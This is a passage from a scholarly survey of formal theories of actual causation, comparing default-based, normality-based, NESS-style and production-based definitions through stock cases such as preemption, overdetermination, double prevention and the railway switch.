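Hitchcock uses defaults to decide when we can trust the but-for test. He takes a variable's default value to be the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening cause. Many defaults are states that persist by themselves. For example, a living person normally stays alive, but in the story of Lazarus, once Lazarus has died, the default is that he stays dead. A default need not be an absence, since normal digestion is also a default. Hitchcock also suggests that human acts that require bodily movement are usually deviant rather than default.

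His principle of sufficient reason holds that a variable takes a deviant value only if at least one variable that directly affects it does too. We apply it to the causal network made up of the candidate cause, the effect and every variable on a path between them. The network is self-contained if each variable that depends on others in the network takes its default value when all of those others do, with variables outside the network kept at their actual values.

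| | The effect depends on the candidate | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | a cause | not a cause |
| Not self-contained | "parasitic dependence", left open | another definition must decide |

In the contrived poisoning, the poison is given only if the antidote is, and Victim lives without either. The network is self-contained and Victim's survival does not depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause of survival. But when a backup poisoner is waiting, the assassin's inaction leads to a deviant event, the backup's poisoning. That network is not self-contained, so the but-for test is not decisive, and freezing can show that the assassin caused the death.

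The other pair of cases differs in the same way. The coffee contains no poison, so Victim would live without the antidote, and the network linking the antidote to his survival is therefore self-contained. The forest would burn without the lightning because there is a lit match on the ground. Burning is deviant, so the network linking the lightning to the fire is not self-contained.

The rule also makes the verdict on the falling boulder more secure. Once the model had a variable for the boulder's being one metre from the hiker's head, freezing made the boulder's fall a cause of his survival. Even with that variable, the network is self-contained, since without the fall there is no danger, no duck and no death. Under the rule, the fall is therefore not a cause, and we don't need to argue that the variable is too far-fetched to include.

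Hall's short circuit is harder for Hitchcock's account. E's firing is deviant, and E fires even when none of C, D, B and F fires, because A stimulates it from outside the network. The network from C to E is therefore not self-contained, and if we apply the modified definition instead, C is a cause. The account thus distinguishes early preemption from the contrived poisoning but not from the short circuit.

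A referee's example raises a further difficulty. Victim's coffee has been poisoned, and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to save him. Both networks are self-contained and his survival depends on neither antidote, so neither is a cause on Hitchcock's account, even though together they saved his life. Hitchcock replies that only the antidote that goes in first neutralises the poison, and that only this antidote is a cause in a model with variables for the state of the coffee after each addition. But this reply does not help if the two antidotes go in at the same time.

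### Late preemption without a variable for the hit

Hitchcock's account handles late preemption without BH, the variable whose meaning Hall questioned. Assassin and Badgirl both poison the coffee that Victim drinks at noon. Assassin's poison kills within an hour, and Badgirl's takes between one and two hours. A and B represent whether Assassin and Badgirl poison the coffee, and D₁ and D₂ represent whether Victim is dead at one o'clock and at two. The equations are D₁ = A and D₂ = max(B, D₁).

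The default for D₁ is that Victim is alive. The default for D₂ is whatever value D₁ has, because the living normally stay alive and the dead stay dead. If we remove Badgirl's poison, Victim is already dead at one and still dead at two, which is the default for D₂. Her network is self-contained and D₂ does not depend on her poison, so she did not cause him to be dead at two.

If we remove Assassin's poison instead, Victim is alive at one and dead at two, which is deviant. Assassin's network is therefore not self-contained, and we need another definition to decide whether the poisoning is a cause. The original and updated definitions allow us to suppose that Badgirl did nothing, in which case D₂ depends on Assassin's poison. The modified definition does not allow this, so with this model Assassin's poisoning is only part of a cause. Hitchcock's solution works best with the kind of definition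 that Halpern later gave up.

### Ranking witnesses by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock compare whole situations. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), a world is an assignment of values to a model's endogenous variables. It need not satisfy the equations, since interventions can break them. A normality ordering specifies which worlds are at least as normal as others, and it may leave two worlds incomparable. AC2(a) then also requires the witness world, in which the effect is absent, to be at least as normal as the actual one.

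For the needless antidote, the two worlds are:

| | Poison | Antidote | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | no | yes | lives |
| Witness world | yes | no | dies |

People do not typically put poison or antidote in coffee. The witness world is more typical than the actual world because it has no antidote, but less typical because it has poison and a death. When each of two worlds is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable unless there is some special reason to rank them. The witness is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, so the antidote is not a cause. For the lightning, the witness is a world with no lightning, match or fire. This world is more normal than the actual world in every respect, so the lightning remains a cause.

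It matters that worlds can be incomparable. Halpern and Hitchcock earlier ranked each world by number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. A world with only poison and a world with only antidote both had rank 1. They say this ranking excludes the antidote as a cause, but the witness has the same rank as the actual world and so passes their test.

The normality ordering can also separate the second pair. In early preemption, holding B fixed and silencing C gives a witness in which C, D and E are silent and no extra cell fires. If silence is typical, this witness is more normal than the actual world, so C is a cause. In the short circuit, the witness also has fewer cells firing, but F fires in it and not in the actual world. The witness and the actual world are therefore incomparable in normality, so C is not a cause.

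This works if we compare worlds only by the values of their variables. But the 2013 paper also treats it as typical for variables to obey their equations, and the early preemption witness violates one because B stays silent even though A fires and C does not. If we count this violation against the witness, C may no longer be a cause under the modified definition. The original and updated definitions can use a witness in which A is also silent, so the backup obeys its equation.

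Normality also bears on the hospital with 100 doctors, where all 100 omissions were but-for causes of Billy's being sick on Tuesday. Halpern and Hitchcock assign these ranks:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (actual) | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

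The witness for the assigned doctor's omission has rank 1 and is more normal than the actual world. The witness for any other doctor's omission has rank 3. Only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause, even though the model also includes the other doctors' omissions.

People who agree on a case's equations can also disagree about its causes. For example, a homeowner is away in hot weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, some also count the neighbour's omission, and others count the omission only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. *Graded Causation and Defaults* represents these positions as different normality orderings on the same model.

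### How much can a modeller decide?

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that this flexibility lets a modeller make any causal claim false by choosing an ordering in which the actual world is more normal than every witness. They reply that modellers must defend their choice of norms, and that psychology and law supply grounds for doing so. Frequency, morality, institutional policy and the proper functioning of organs and machines can all count as norms. Experiments covered in a later section suggest that such norms affect what people call a cause.

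They also argue that we should look for objectivity in the equations, not in actual causation. Judgements of actual causation serve the narrower purpose of assigning responsibility after the event, so it is less surprising if they depend on norms.

But the extra requirement also excludes undisputed causes. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light, as drivers normally do, and the car stops. Braking is a but-for cause of the stop. In the only witness, the driver runs the light, which is less normal than what happened, so braking does not count as a cause under this requirement. Halpern suggests that an event we expected may not need a cause. That is plausible for Victim's survival but much less plausible for the car's stopping.

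The 2013 paper also uses normality to rank causes by their most normal witnesses, so that one event can be more of a cause than another. If we kept this ranking but dropped the extra requirement, braking would again be a cause. But so would the needless antidote, and it would rank equally with the assassin's restraint, because both have the same witness, in which Victim drinks poison without an antidote.

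### Can better models replace defaults?

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, in *Cause without Default* (2017), argue that we can do without defaults if we choose our models carefully. The needless antidote case illustrates this. Let P = 1 if there is poison and G = 1 if the antidote is given, and add a variable K that equals 1 if the antidote neutralises poison. Then K = min(P, G), and Victim dies if P = 1 and K = 0. In the actual case, P = 0, G = 1 and K = 0.

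Victim's survival depends on the antidote only if we suppose there was poison. AC2(b) then lets us return K to its actual value of 0, and Victim dies despite the antidote. The antidote is therefore not a cause under the original or the updated definition. Under the modified definition it is no longer even part of a cause, because the absence of poison is now a cause by itself. If we add poison while holding fixed that nothing was neutralised, Victim dies.

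K plays the same role as BH in the rock-throwing case, and it seems at least as easy to justify, since neutralising a poison is a real chemical process. No comparable process would show that the match in the forest fire did nothing. The two cases had the same equations only because the coffee model left out something relevant.

This treatment does not work for the contrived poisoning. The antidote neutralises Buddy's poison, so K = 1. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, K becomes 0 and Victim dies, so the antidote is still a cause under all three definitions. A modeller could avoid this result by leaving out the poison, but that would omit half the story. A defender of careful modelling could instead accept the verdict, since opinion on this case is divided. The argument for defaults is therefore strongest for people who are sure that Assistant's antidote was not a cause.

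Defaults do not resolve every case either. In Schumacher's version of the railway switch example, where both tracks are blocked, the original and updated definitions make throwing the switch a cause of the train's failure to arrive.

A normality condition excludes the switch as a cause when both tracks are clear, because the witness then requires a blocked track, which is less normal than a clear one. When both tracks are blocked, the witness requires a clear track, so the condition doesn't exclude the switch. Ranking causes by the normality of their witnesses does not help, because the witness for the blockage on the left, which stopped the train, also clears exactly one track. The switch therefore ranks as high as that blockage. Hall's reductions give the same results if a clear track is the default.

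The modified definition does slightly better because it counts the switch as only part of a cause. This result follows from the requirement that variables be held fixed only at their actual values, not from considerations of normality.

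## Do accounts based on sufficient conditions do better?

The definitions so far require the effect to depend on the cause under some change. An older approach starts from sets of conditions that guarantee the effect. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit.

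Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". He judged sufficiency against a background, the causal field, so the conditions for a house fire need not include the absence of a nuclear explosion.

Mackie usually added that an INUS condition is the cause on a particular occasion only if the rest of its set is present and no sufficient set without it is present. These requirements exclude preempted causes. Suppose a man's excitement would have brought on a fatal stroke, but an unrelated heart attack kills him first. The heart attack prevents the stroke, so a condition needed for the excitement to be fatal is missing. Strevens (2007) argues in *Mackie Remixed* that Mackie's account gives the best treatment of preemption.

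The same requirement implies that neither of two rocks that hit at the same time is a cause of the shattering. Mackie accepted results of this kind because he thought that if two bullets passed through a man's heart at once, people would hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death.

### Two fires

The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped the requirement that no other sufficient set be present. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions. Wright calls this weak necessity, because the cause need only be necessary for the set to be sufficient, not for the effect to occur.

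Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough. The first fire and the house's flammable timber form a sufficient set, but the timber alone is not sufficient, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason. Unlike with the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions, we don't have to suppose that one fire was absent while testing the other. If neither fire could have burned down the house alone, both belong to one sufficient set that needs each of them, so both are again causes.

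Now suppose the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives. Wright calls this preemptive causation, and he calls the case of the merging fires duplicative causation. On his view the second fire belongs to no sufficient set, because any such set would have to include the condition that the house was still standing when that fire arrived.

Whether this is right depends on what "sufficient" means. In the refined rock-throwing model, the bottle shatters whenever Billy throws, whether or not Suzy does. If a set is sufficient whenever the effect follows from it, Billy's throw is sufficient by itself. The empty set is not sufficient, since the bottle survives if neither child throws. Billy's throw therefore passes the test, as does the second fire. Plain logical sufficiency also ignores the direction of causation, since a low barometer reading can guarantee that the air pressure is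 low without causing it.

Wright answers that the test needs causal sufficiency. In his explanation, quoted in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020), a set is causally sufficient if it fulfils every condition in the "if" part of a causal law, and such laws run only from cause to effect. The conditions in the law about fires destroying houses presumably include that there is a house to burn.

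### The poisoned tea

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argues that this answer needs a formal definition of sufficiency. He discusses Wright's case in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright would say that the poisoning is not a cause because Victoria was not alive when the poison would have taken effect.

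Halpern replies that poisoning the tea and drinking it are just as sufficient for death without that extra condition, because either the poison kills Victoria or she is already dead by the time it would take effect. He also doubts that the list of conditions would ever end, since some people might be immune to the poison and someone might have given Victoria an antidote.

In his own version, a set of events is sufficient for an effect if bringing about those events produces the effect in every context of the model. The set is strongly sufficient if it remains sufficient when we add any other events that actually happened. An event is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual events that would not be strongly sufficient without it.

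To apply this to the tea, Halpern adds a variable that equals 1 if Victoria is alive until the poison takes effect and then dies. Its actual value is 0, and if we hold it there in a context where Sharon does not shoot, Victoria survives the poisoned tea. The poisoning is therefore sufficient but not strongly sufficient. Sharon's shot kills Victoria whichever other actual facts we hold fixed, so it is a cause. The new variable has the same role as BH in the rock-throwing model.

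Halpern's version agrees with the updated Halpern-Pearl definition on all the examples in Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper, and it allows only single events as causes. The two definitions differ in a case he constructs, where Ann and Bob both vote for a candidate and two scanners record Bob's vote. The candidate wins if Ann votes for her or if both scanners show Bob's vote, but Ann would wipe the scanners if she did not vote for her.

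Under the updated definition, the two scanner readings are a cause together, but neither is a cause alone. To make the result depend on them, we must suppose that Ann did not vote for the candidate. Restoring one reading to its actual value is then not enough for the candidate to win, because without Ann's vote the other scanner has no vote to record. Under Halpern's NESS version, each reading is a cause, because the pair guarantees the candidate's victory and neither reading does so alone.

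The requirement that a set be sufficient in every context can be too strong. Suppose bad weather would have cancelled an election, and the weather is part of the context. No set of votes then guarantees a win in every context, so the victory has no cause. Halpern suggests considering only some contexts, but the modeller then has to choose which.

Beckers points out a more basic problem, using the trainee assassin and his supervisor. Suppose the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots the victim. Her shot is a but-for cause of the death. But the victim dies in every context of this model, and adding actual facts does not change that, so the empty set is already strongly sufficient and her shot is not a cause under Halpern's version.

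### One equation at a time

Beckers instead treats each structural equation as a combination of causal laws and tests for sufficiency one equation at a time. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if some other variables have actual values W = w such that:

- C = c and W = w together make E equal e, whatever values all the remaining variables take.
- W = w alone does not.

An event is a NESS cause of another if a chain of direct NESS causes connects them. The variables between the two form the path of the chain.

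Under this definition, Billy's throw is not a cause of the shattering. The equation for the shattering contains only the two hits, so a chain from his throw would have to pass through BH. But Suzy's hit is enough by itself to make BH 0, so Billy's throw did not contribute to that value.

But NESS causation is transitive, as causation was for Lewis, so the falling boulder again causes the hiker to survive. The boulder makes him duck, and ducking guarantees his survival. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition. In earlier work with Vennekens, he had required that some alternative to the cause not be a NESS cause of the same effect. That earlier requirement excludes the boulder, but it also excludes the trainee's shot, because if the trainee had not fired, his failure to fire would have led to the death through the supervisor.

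The counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, compares paths instead. C = c is a cause of E = e if it is a NESS cause along some path, and some alternative value of C would not be a NESS cause of E = e along that path or any path made up only of its variables. The trainee's shot is a cause because it kills directly, while his failure to fire would kill only through the supervisor, who is not on the direct path. The boulder ensures survival through the duck, while its absence would ensure survival directly. The direct path has no intermediate variables, so it counts as part of the path through the duck, and the boulder is not a cause of survival.

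The table applies CNESS to the four patterns, using the early preemption network, the refined rock-throwing model and the two forest fires.

| Pattern and candidate | Actual chain to the effect | Chain to the same effect if we change the candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption, C | C, D, E | C, B, E | a cause |
| Early preemption, backup A | none | none | not a cause |
| Late preemption, Suzy's throw | ST, SH, BS | ST, SH, BH, BS | a cause |
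| Late preemption, Billy's throw | none | none | not a cause |
| Symmetric overdetermination, lightning | L, F | none | a cause |
| Conjunctive causation, lightning | L, F | none | a cause |

The match has the same status as the lightning in both fires. CNESS thus gives the expected results for preemption and counts each overdetermining event as a cause by itself. But like the original and updated definitions, it lists the same causes for the disjunctive and conjunctive fires.

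CNESS also partly avoids Hall's objection to BH = 0. Suzy's throw is a cause because her hit guarantees the shattering, and the bottle would have survived if neither rock had reached it. We do not have to suppose that Billy threw accurately and missed an intact bottle. If we give BH its third value, for a rock that arrives when no bottle is there, Suzy's throw is a cause whichever way we fill in the disputed entry for BS. The entry still matters for Billy's throw, which is a cause if the entry is 1 but not if it is 0.

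### Twelve definitions

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, approaches the question more generally. Pearl had originally motivated his theory with the NESS idea, and Beckers asks which formal definitions actually express it. He distinguishes three ways in which a set of values can be sufficient for an effect:

- **Weak sufficiency.** The effect occurs if we set the variables to those values and let the equations determine everything else.
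- **Direct sufficiency.** The effect occurs whatever values all the other variables take.
- **Strong sufficiency.** The set is directly sufficient for a network of values that includes the effect. Only variables outside the network may vary freely.

Suppose A = X and Y = A, and all three equal 1. X = 1 is weakly sufficient for Y = 1, but not directly sufficient, because we could set A to 0, which would make Y equal 0. It is strongly sufficient, because it guarantees A = 1 and Y = 1 together.

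Each kind of sufficiency can apply in every context or only in the actual one, which gives six notions. Beckers combines these with two readings of necessity to get twelve definitions. On the contrastive reading, the set stops being sufficient if we give the cause some other value, and on the minimal reading, if we leave the cause out.

One of the twelve, which combines weak sufficiency in the actual context with contrastive necessity, is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. A set of actual conditions is automatically sufficient in this sense, which is also why the modified definition needs no sufficiency clause. Contrastive necessity then requires that some different value of the cause removes the effect while the other variables in the set keep their actual values, which is the modified AC2. The original and updated definitions match none of the twelve. Their contingencies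 can include events that did not happen, and such events cannot belong to a set of actual conditions.

No event can satisfy the minimal reading with this kind of sufficiency, since the effect also occurs if we leave the cause out and change nothing. Because several of the others are equivalent, only five alternatives to the modified definition remain. Beckers rejects four of them:

- With direct sufficiency, only variables in the effect's own equation can be causes.
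- With weak sufficiency in every context and minimal necessity, some but-for causes do not count.
- With weak sufficiency in every context and contrastive necessity, Billy's throw is a cause, as with plain logical sufficiency.
- With strong sufficiency and minimal necessity, the engineer's switch is a cause of the train's arrival.

He recommends the fifth definition, which combines strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity. For X = x to cause Y = y, it must be strongly sufficient for Y = y along a network N, together with the actual values of some variables W. There must also be another value x′ that, with the same W, is not sufficient along N or any part of N. X must also be minimal. This definition gives the same verdicts as CNESS on the four patterns.

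### Differences from the modified definition

In symmetric overdetermination, each event is a full cause under Beckers's definition and only part of a cause under the modified one. The difference is larger in an example from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader and his followers all shoot a victim at once, and any one shot would have been fatal. The followers shoot only because the leader does. Under the modified definition, the leader's action is a but-for cause, and the followers' shots are not even parts of causes. Under Beckers's definition, every shot is a cause, since each guarantees the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call the modified definition's result morally intolerable, and it does seem wrong, since the followers' shots are no less deadly because they were obeying him.

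Beckers also tests the definitions on a loaded-gun example. The prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loaded the gun and C shot. The cases in the table differ in whether B shot and in how B's and C's decisions are related.

| B's and C's decisions | Did B shoot? | Loading, modified definition | Loading, Beckers's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | part of a cause | a cause |
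| B shoots only if C does | yes | not a cause | a cause |
| C shoots only if B does | yes | part of a cause | a cause |
| Independent | no | not a cause | not a cause |
| B shoots only if C does not | no | not a cause | not a cause |
| C shoots only if B does not | no | part of a cause | not a cause |

The last row is the most awkward for the modified definition. Under that definition, loading the gun is part of a cause of the death even though nobody fired that gun, because if A had not loaded it and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Under Beckers's definition, loading the gun is a cause if and only if B shot, which is much closer to what most people would expect.

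Beckers's definition counts all five votes in the ranch round-up example as causes. He says that it counts only the first two, and claims this as another advantage over the modified definition, which includes the three opposing votes as parts of causes. But the first vote and the three opposing votes together guarantee a round-up. If the second voter votes in favour, the first two agree, and if he votes against, the first voter is the lone dissenter and wins. The guarantee fails if we change any one of the opposing votes, because the second voter could then give the other side a majority. Each opposing vote is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause under his definition.

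His definition also does not solve the problem of unequal contributions. Wright discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent when 14 are enough to cause injury. Halpern uses the case to ask which events may belong to a sufficient set. If the set may include the fact that the first defendant discharged at least one unit, then this fact and the second defendant's 13 units are sufficient together, and the second defendant is a cause.

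Beckers's sets contain only exact values, and the first defendant's 15 units are enough alone. So if the first defendant could have discharged nothing, the second is not a cause. If the first had to discharge at least one unit, the second's 13 units guarantee the injury, so the second is a cause. The second defendant's status depends on the first one's options, just as Jane's status depended on Julie's options in Dyrkolbotn's poisoning case.

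### Objections

Beckers gives an abstract example in which something is a cause under his recommended definition even though the effect does not depend on it under any intervention. A railway can illustrate the example. If an engineer throws a switch, a running train takes the main line. If she does not, it takes a side line that forks, and a lever determines which branch it follows. All the tracks rejoin before the station. A single variable records which track the train takes, or that it is not running.

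Under the recommended definition, throwing the switch is a cause of the arrival, because it guarantees that a running train takes a particular track, while leaving the switch alone does not. If the side line did not fork, throwing the switch would not be a cause. Beckers finds both answers plausible in the abstract case, but it is hard to see why a fork in a track that the train never took should matter. CNESS avoids this result, because leaving the switch alone would also lead to the arrival through the variable for the track.

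Neither of Beckers's definitions uses defaults, so neither can distinguish cases that have the same equations. The needless antidote counts as a full cause of Victim's survival, just as the lightning counts as a cause of the fire, and Assistant's antidote counts as a cause in the contrived poisoning. The verdicts also change when we remove inessential variables. Without the silent backup cell B, the early preemption network has the same equations as the boulder story, so C no longer counts as a cause.

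Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, reports that the legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects this whole approach, along with any other account that treats particular causes as instances of general laws. Moore thinks we simply recognise causation when we see it. This view avoids defining sufficiency, but it gives no help when people disagree about a case.

Andreas and Guenther accept the role of laws and combine sufficiency with defaults. In their 2025 account, we remove facts and equations from a model until it leaves open whether C and E occurred, keeping as many facts as possible. C is a cause of E if E follows when we add C back, subject to a condition about which removed facts are deviant. They present this account as superior to counterfactual accounts.

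In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) proves that Andreas and Guenther's account is equivalent to one of their earlier theories based on regularities, and to a counterfactual version in which we suppose that C did not occur and check that E does not follow. The second equivalence holds because if E followed both from C and from its absence, it would follow from the rest of the model alone, so the model would not have left E open. Since the versions agree on every case, Andreas and Guenther cannot use the account's verdicts to show that sufficiency is a better starting point than counterfactuals.

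Beckers also argues that their papers disagree about why early preemption differs from the railway switch. Their earlier accounts relied on the structure of the equations, but the later ones rely on defaults. The later accounts therefore fail to count the preempting cause as a cause when the backup process is not deviant. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) had already proposed another definition, under which the effect must depend on the cause in some simplified version of the model. The definition also covers models whose equations leave some outcomes open.

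## Do accounts based on how the effect is produced do better?

Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Tests of dependence and sufficiency capture this difference indirectly, through what would have happened or what certain facts guarantee. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall looks at the process itself. He argues that "cause" covers two relations between events, dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and production, in which the cause helps to bring about the effect.

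Hall holds that production is transitive, local and intrinsic. Local means that a continuous series of events in space and time links a cause to its effect. Intrinsic means that whether a process is causal depends only on its own character and the laws of nature. Intrinsicness is also the idea behind Lewis's quasi-dependence, and it makes Suzy's throw a producer of the shattering whether or not Billy throws too. When two rocks land together, each throw produces the shattering, even though the shattering does not depend on either throw alone.

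### Double prevention

In Hall's example of dependence without production, Suzy pilots a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot hundreds of miles from Suzy, who bombs her target without knowing of the fight. If Billy had not fired, the pilot would have shot Suzy down. This is double prevention, because Billy's shot prevents an attack that would have prevented the bombing. The equations are T = 1 − B and G = 1 − T, where B is the shot, T is the attack on Suzy and G is the bombing. Setting B to 0 makes G equal 0, so the shot is a but-for cause, and it counts as a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions.

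Hall argues that the shot did not produce the bombing, because no series of events runs from the shot to the bomber. We could try to fill the gap with absences, such as the enemy pilot's failure to approach. But if these absences are located anywhere, they are where he would have flown. His route would have met the one Suzy would have taken under attack, which may not be the one she actually took.

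The dependence is not intrinsic either. Suppose the pilot was waiting for orders. If his base would have told him to attack the nearest target, the bombing depends on Billy's shot. If his base would have ordered him home, the bombing does not depend on the shot, although the shot, the crash and Suzy's flight are the same in both cases.

Transitivity also causes trouble. The pilot's alarm clock woke him, and without it he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot down. If causation is transitive and dependence is enough for causation, the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing. Yet it only helped to create a threat to the bombing and the response that removed that threat.

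Hall concludes that the shot caused the bombing only in the sense of dependence, and that omissions can be causes only in that sense. The alarm clock example supports this conclusion only for those who want to keep transitivity, which Hitchcock had already given up. Locality and intrinsicness matter more to Hall's case, because they distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's without holding any variable fixed.

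Hall noticed that production also depends on how much detail we include. Suppose a cell E fires if and only if cells C and D both fire, and both do. D seems to help produce E's firing. But D may turn out to work by silencing a cell B, which C would otherwise have made fire and which would then have silenced E. The equations are then B = min(C, 1 − D) and E = min(C, 1 − B). E still fires exactly when C and D both do, but D now acts by double prevention, so it no longer counts as a producer.

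In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) distinguishes two kinds of double prevention and argues that the usual theoretical arguments show only that one of them, "blocking" double prevention, is not causation.

### Adding the order of events

Beckers and Vennekens later combined dependence and production in one definition. They take dependence to be sufficient for causation and production to be necessary, then look for a relation in between. Their definition has three steps:

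1. C contributes to E if it is a NESS cause of E, in the sense of the previous section.
2. Every actual event gets a time. An absence gets the time of the event that finally ruled out whatever is absent. C directly produces E if it is a direct NESS cause of E through a set of facts that were all in place by the time E occurred. Longer cases of production are chains of direct ones.
3. C is a cause of E if C produces E and the absence of C would not have produced E.

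They prove that E depends on C exactly when C produces E and C's absence would have produced E's absence. The third step weakens the second half of this condition to require only that C's absence not lead to E.

For late preemption, let SA and BA stand for the arrival of each rock at the bottle's location. The equations SA = ST, BA = BT and BS = max(SA, BA) treat Suzy and Billy alike, and only the times differ. Billy's rock arrived after the bottle had shattered, so his throw did not produce the shattering. Suzy's throw did, and her not throwing would have produced only the absence of her rock, so her throw is the only cause.

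If the rocks arrive together, both throws produce the shattering. Neither child would have produced it by holding back, so each throw is a cause. In conjunctive causation, the effect depends on each throw, so each is again a cause.

This model does not need BH, so it avoids Hall's objection that BH = 0 has two meanings. Beckers and Vennekens also object to the equation BH = min(BT, 1 − SH), because Suzy's rock is not part of the mechanism that carries Billy's to the bottle. If only Billy throws, the equation implies that Suzy's failure to throw helps produce the shattering.

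In early preemption, Billy throws only if Suzy does not, so BT = 1 − ST. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but her not throwing would also have produced it, through Billy. Her throw is therefore not a cause, just as Beckers and Vennekens had held for the poisoner with a backup. They would represent doubt about Billy's aim with a variable for his accuracy, whose value is undetermined because he never threw. If he would have missed for at least one possible value of that variable, Suzy's throw is a cause.

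This treats the two kinds of preemption very differently. If Billy is certain to throw accurately, Suzy's throw is not a cause when he holds back because of her, but it is a cause when he throws anyway, as in late preemption.

In one example from Beckers and Vennekens, Billy throws if Suzy does not or if he feels like it. He feels like it and throws, and then Suzy throws harder and her rock arrives first. Beckers and Vennekens count her throw as a cause, because her not throwing would have come too late to produce Billy's throw. Now suppose Billy still feels like throwing but does so a moment after Suzy. Her not throwing would then have come early enough to produce his throw, so their definition no longer counts her throw as a cause. It is hard to see why this small change in timing should matter when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle in both cases.

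### Switches and reliable backups

The same clause excludes the engineer's switch as a cause, because leaving it alone would also have produced the train's arrival. Halpern and Pearl were willing to count the switch as a cause because a track might fail. Beckers and Vennekens reply that a modeller who takes that possibility seriously should represent it as real uncertainty. Their account then also counts the switch as a cause. Without such uncertainty, they see no reason to consider a situation in which the train is on neither track.

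That defence does not cover late preemption, where the Halpern-Pearl tests require us to suppose that Billy's accurate throw misses. Beckers and Vennekens ask why, if we may ignore his accuracy, we may not also suppose that Suzy missed and Billy did not throw, and conclude that his throw was a cause too. The Halpern-Pearl clauses block this conclusion, but Beckers and Vennekens object that no single idea of what a contingency represents explains why the clauses allow one supposition and not the other.

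Their 2012 paper also gives a football example in which Barcelona leads the league by four points with one match left. A win is worth three points, so the title is already certain. Barcelona then wins the match and becomes champion. Beckers and Vennekens say that the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the win as a cause of the title, while most people would not. Whether the definition counts the win as a cause depends on the model. If the only other variable is whether the lead was big enough, the win is a cause under the original and updated definitions but only part of a cause under the modified one.

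They compare this with a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a patient certain to die within three months. People disagree about whether the injection caused the patient to die within that time. Beckers and Vennekens attribute the disagreement to the moral content of the case, and think a formal definition should ignore that content. Moral content explains only some of the disagreement, since many people would say that Suzy broke the bottle even if nobody cared about it.

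Beckers and Vennekens's definition treats the contrived poisoning as a switch, so Assistant's antidote is not a cause of Victim's survival. In the case of the needless antidote, the verdict depends on timing. If Bodyguard adds the antidote after the assassin has decided against using the poison, it is not a cause, because the coffee can no longer become lethal. If he adds it before the assassin changes his mind, it is a cause, even if Victim never drinks the coffee. Beckers and Vennekens admit that this sounds counterintuitive and attribute it to the vagueness of when an omission happens. But that vagueness also weakens the verdict they want, which requires a definite time for the assassin's not acting.

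### Leaving the effect open

Andreas and Guenther object to any account that tests for dependence under contingencies. Holding variables fixed solves preemption but also gives the wrong verdicts in the engineer's switch and falling boulder cases, and without it these accounts have no obvious way to handle preemption.

Andreas and Guenther instead start with the equations and a list of the actual facts, then remove facts until the rest no longer settle whether the effect occurs. In their preliminary definition, c is a cause of e if:

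- c and e both occurred.
- Some part of the list leaves e open, and setting c to its actual value then guarantees e. This must remain true when we also hold any actual facts in place by intervention.

For overdetermination, let e = c ∨ a, with both c and a firing. If we keep the fact that a fired, e already follows, so we remove all the facts. Adding c then guarantees e whatever a does, so c is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is a. Under the original and updated definitions we suppose that the other cell was silent, whereas here we only set aside the information that it fired.

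For early preemption, the equations are d = c, b = a ∧ ¬c and e = d ∨ b. We keep only the fact that b was silent. This leaves open whether e fires, because c and a might both be silent. Adding c makes d fire, and therefore e, whichever other actual facts we keep, so c is a cause of e.

If we remove every fact and add a, e is also guaranteed, because either c fires or b does. But if we hold b silent, as it actually is, e is no longer guaranteed, since c might be silent too, so the backup a is not a cause. Late preemption works the same way, with BH in place of b. Ruling out Billy's throw as a cause still requires us to hold BH at 0 while he throws, so Hall's objection to that variable applies here too.

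For the simple switch, let f stand for throwing the switch, with r = f, l = ¬f and e = l ∨ r. The equations guarantee that the train arrives, so removing facts never leaves e open and f is not a cause. For the same reason, nothing else in the model counts as a cause of the arrival, not even the train's taking the right-hand track, on which the arrival depends. The simplest model of early preemption, with BT = 1 − ST and WB = max(ST, BT), has the same problem, since the window breaks whatever Suzy does and so nothing in the model counts as a cause of its breaking. The account succeeds with the fuller network only because a might have been silent.

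A more realistic switch needs a further condition. Let g and h represent whether the left and right tracks are usable, so that l = g ∧ ¬f, r = f ∧ h and e = l ∨ r. If we keep only h, the arrival is open and adding f guarantees it. The preliminary definition therefore counts the switch as a cause. Andreas and Guenther add a third clause:

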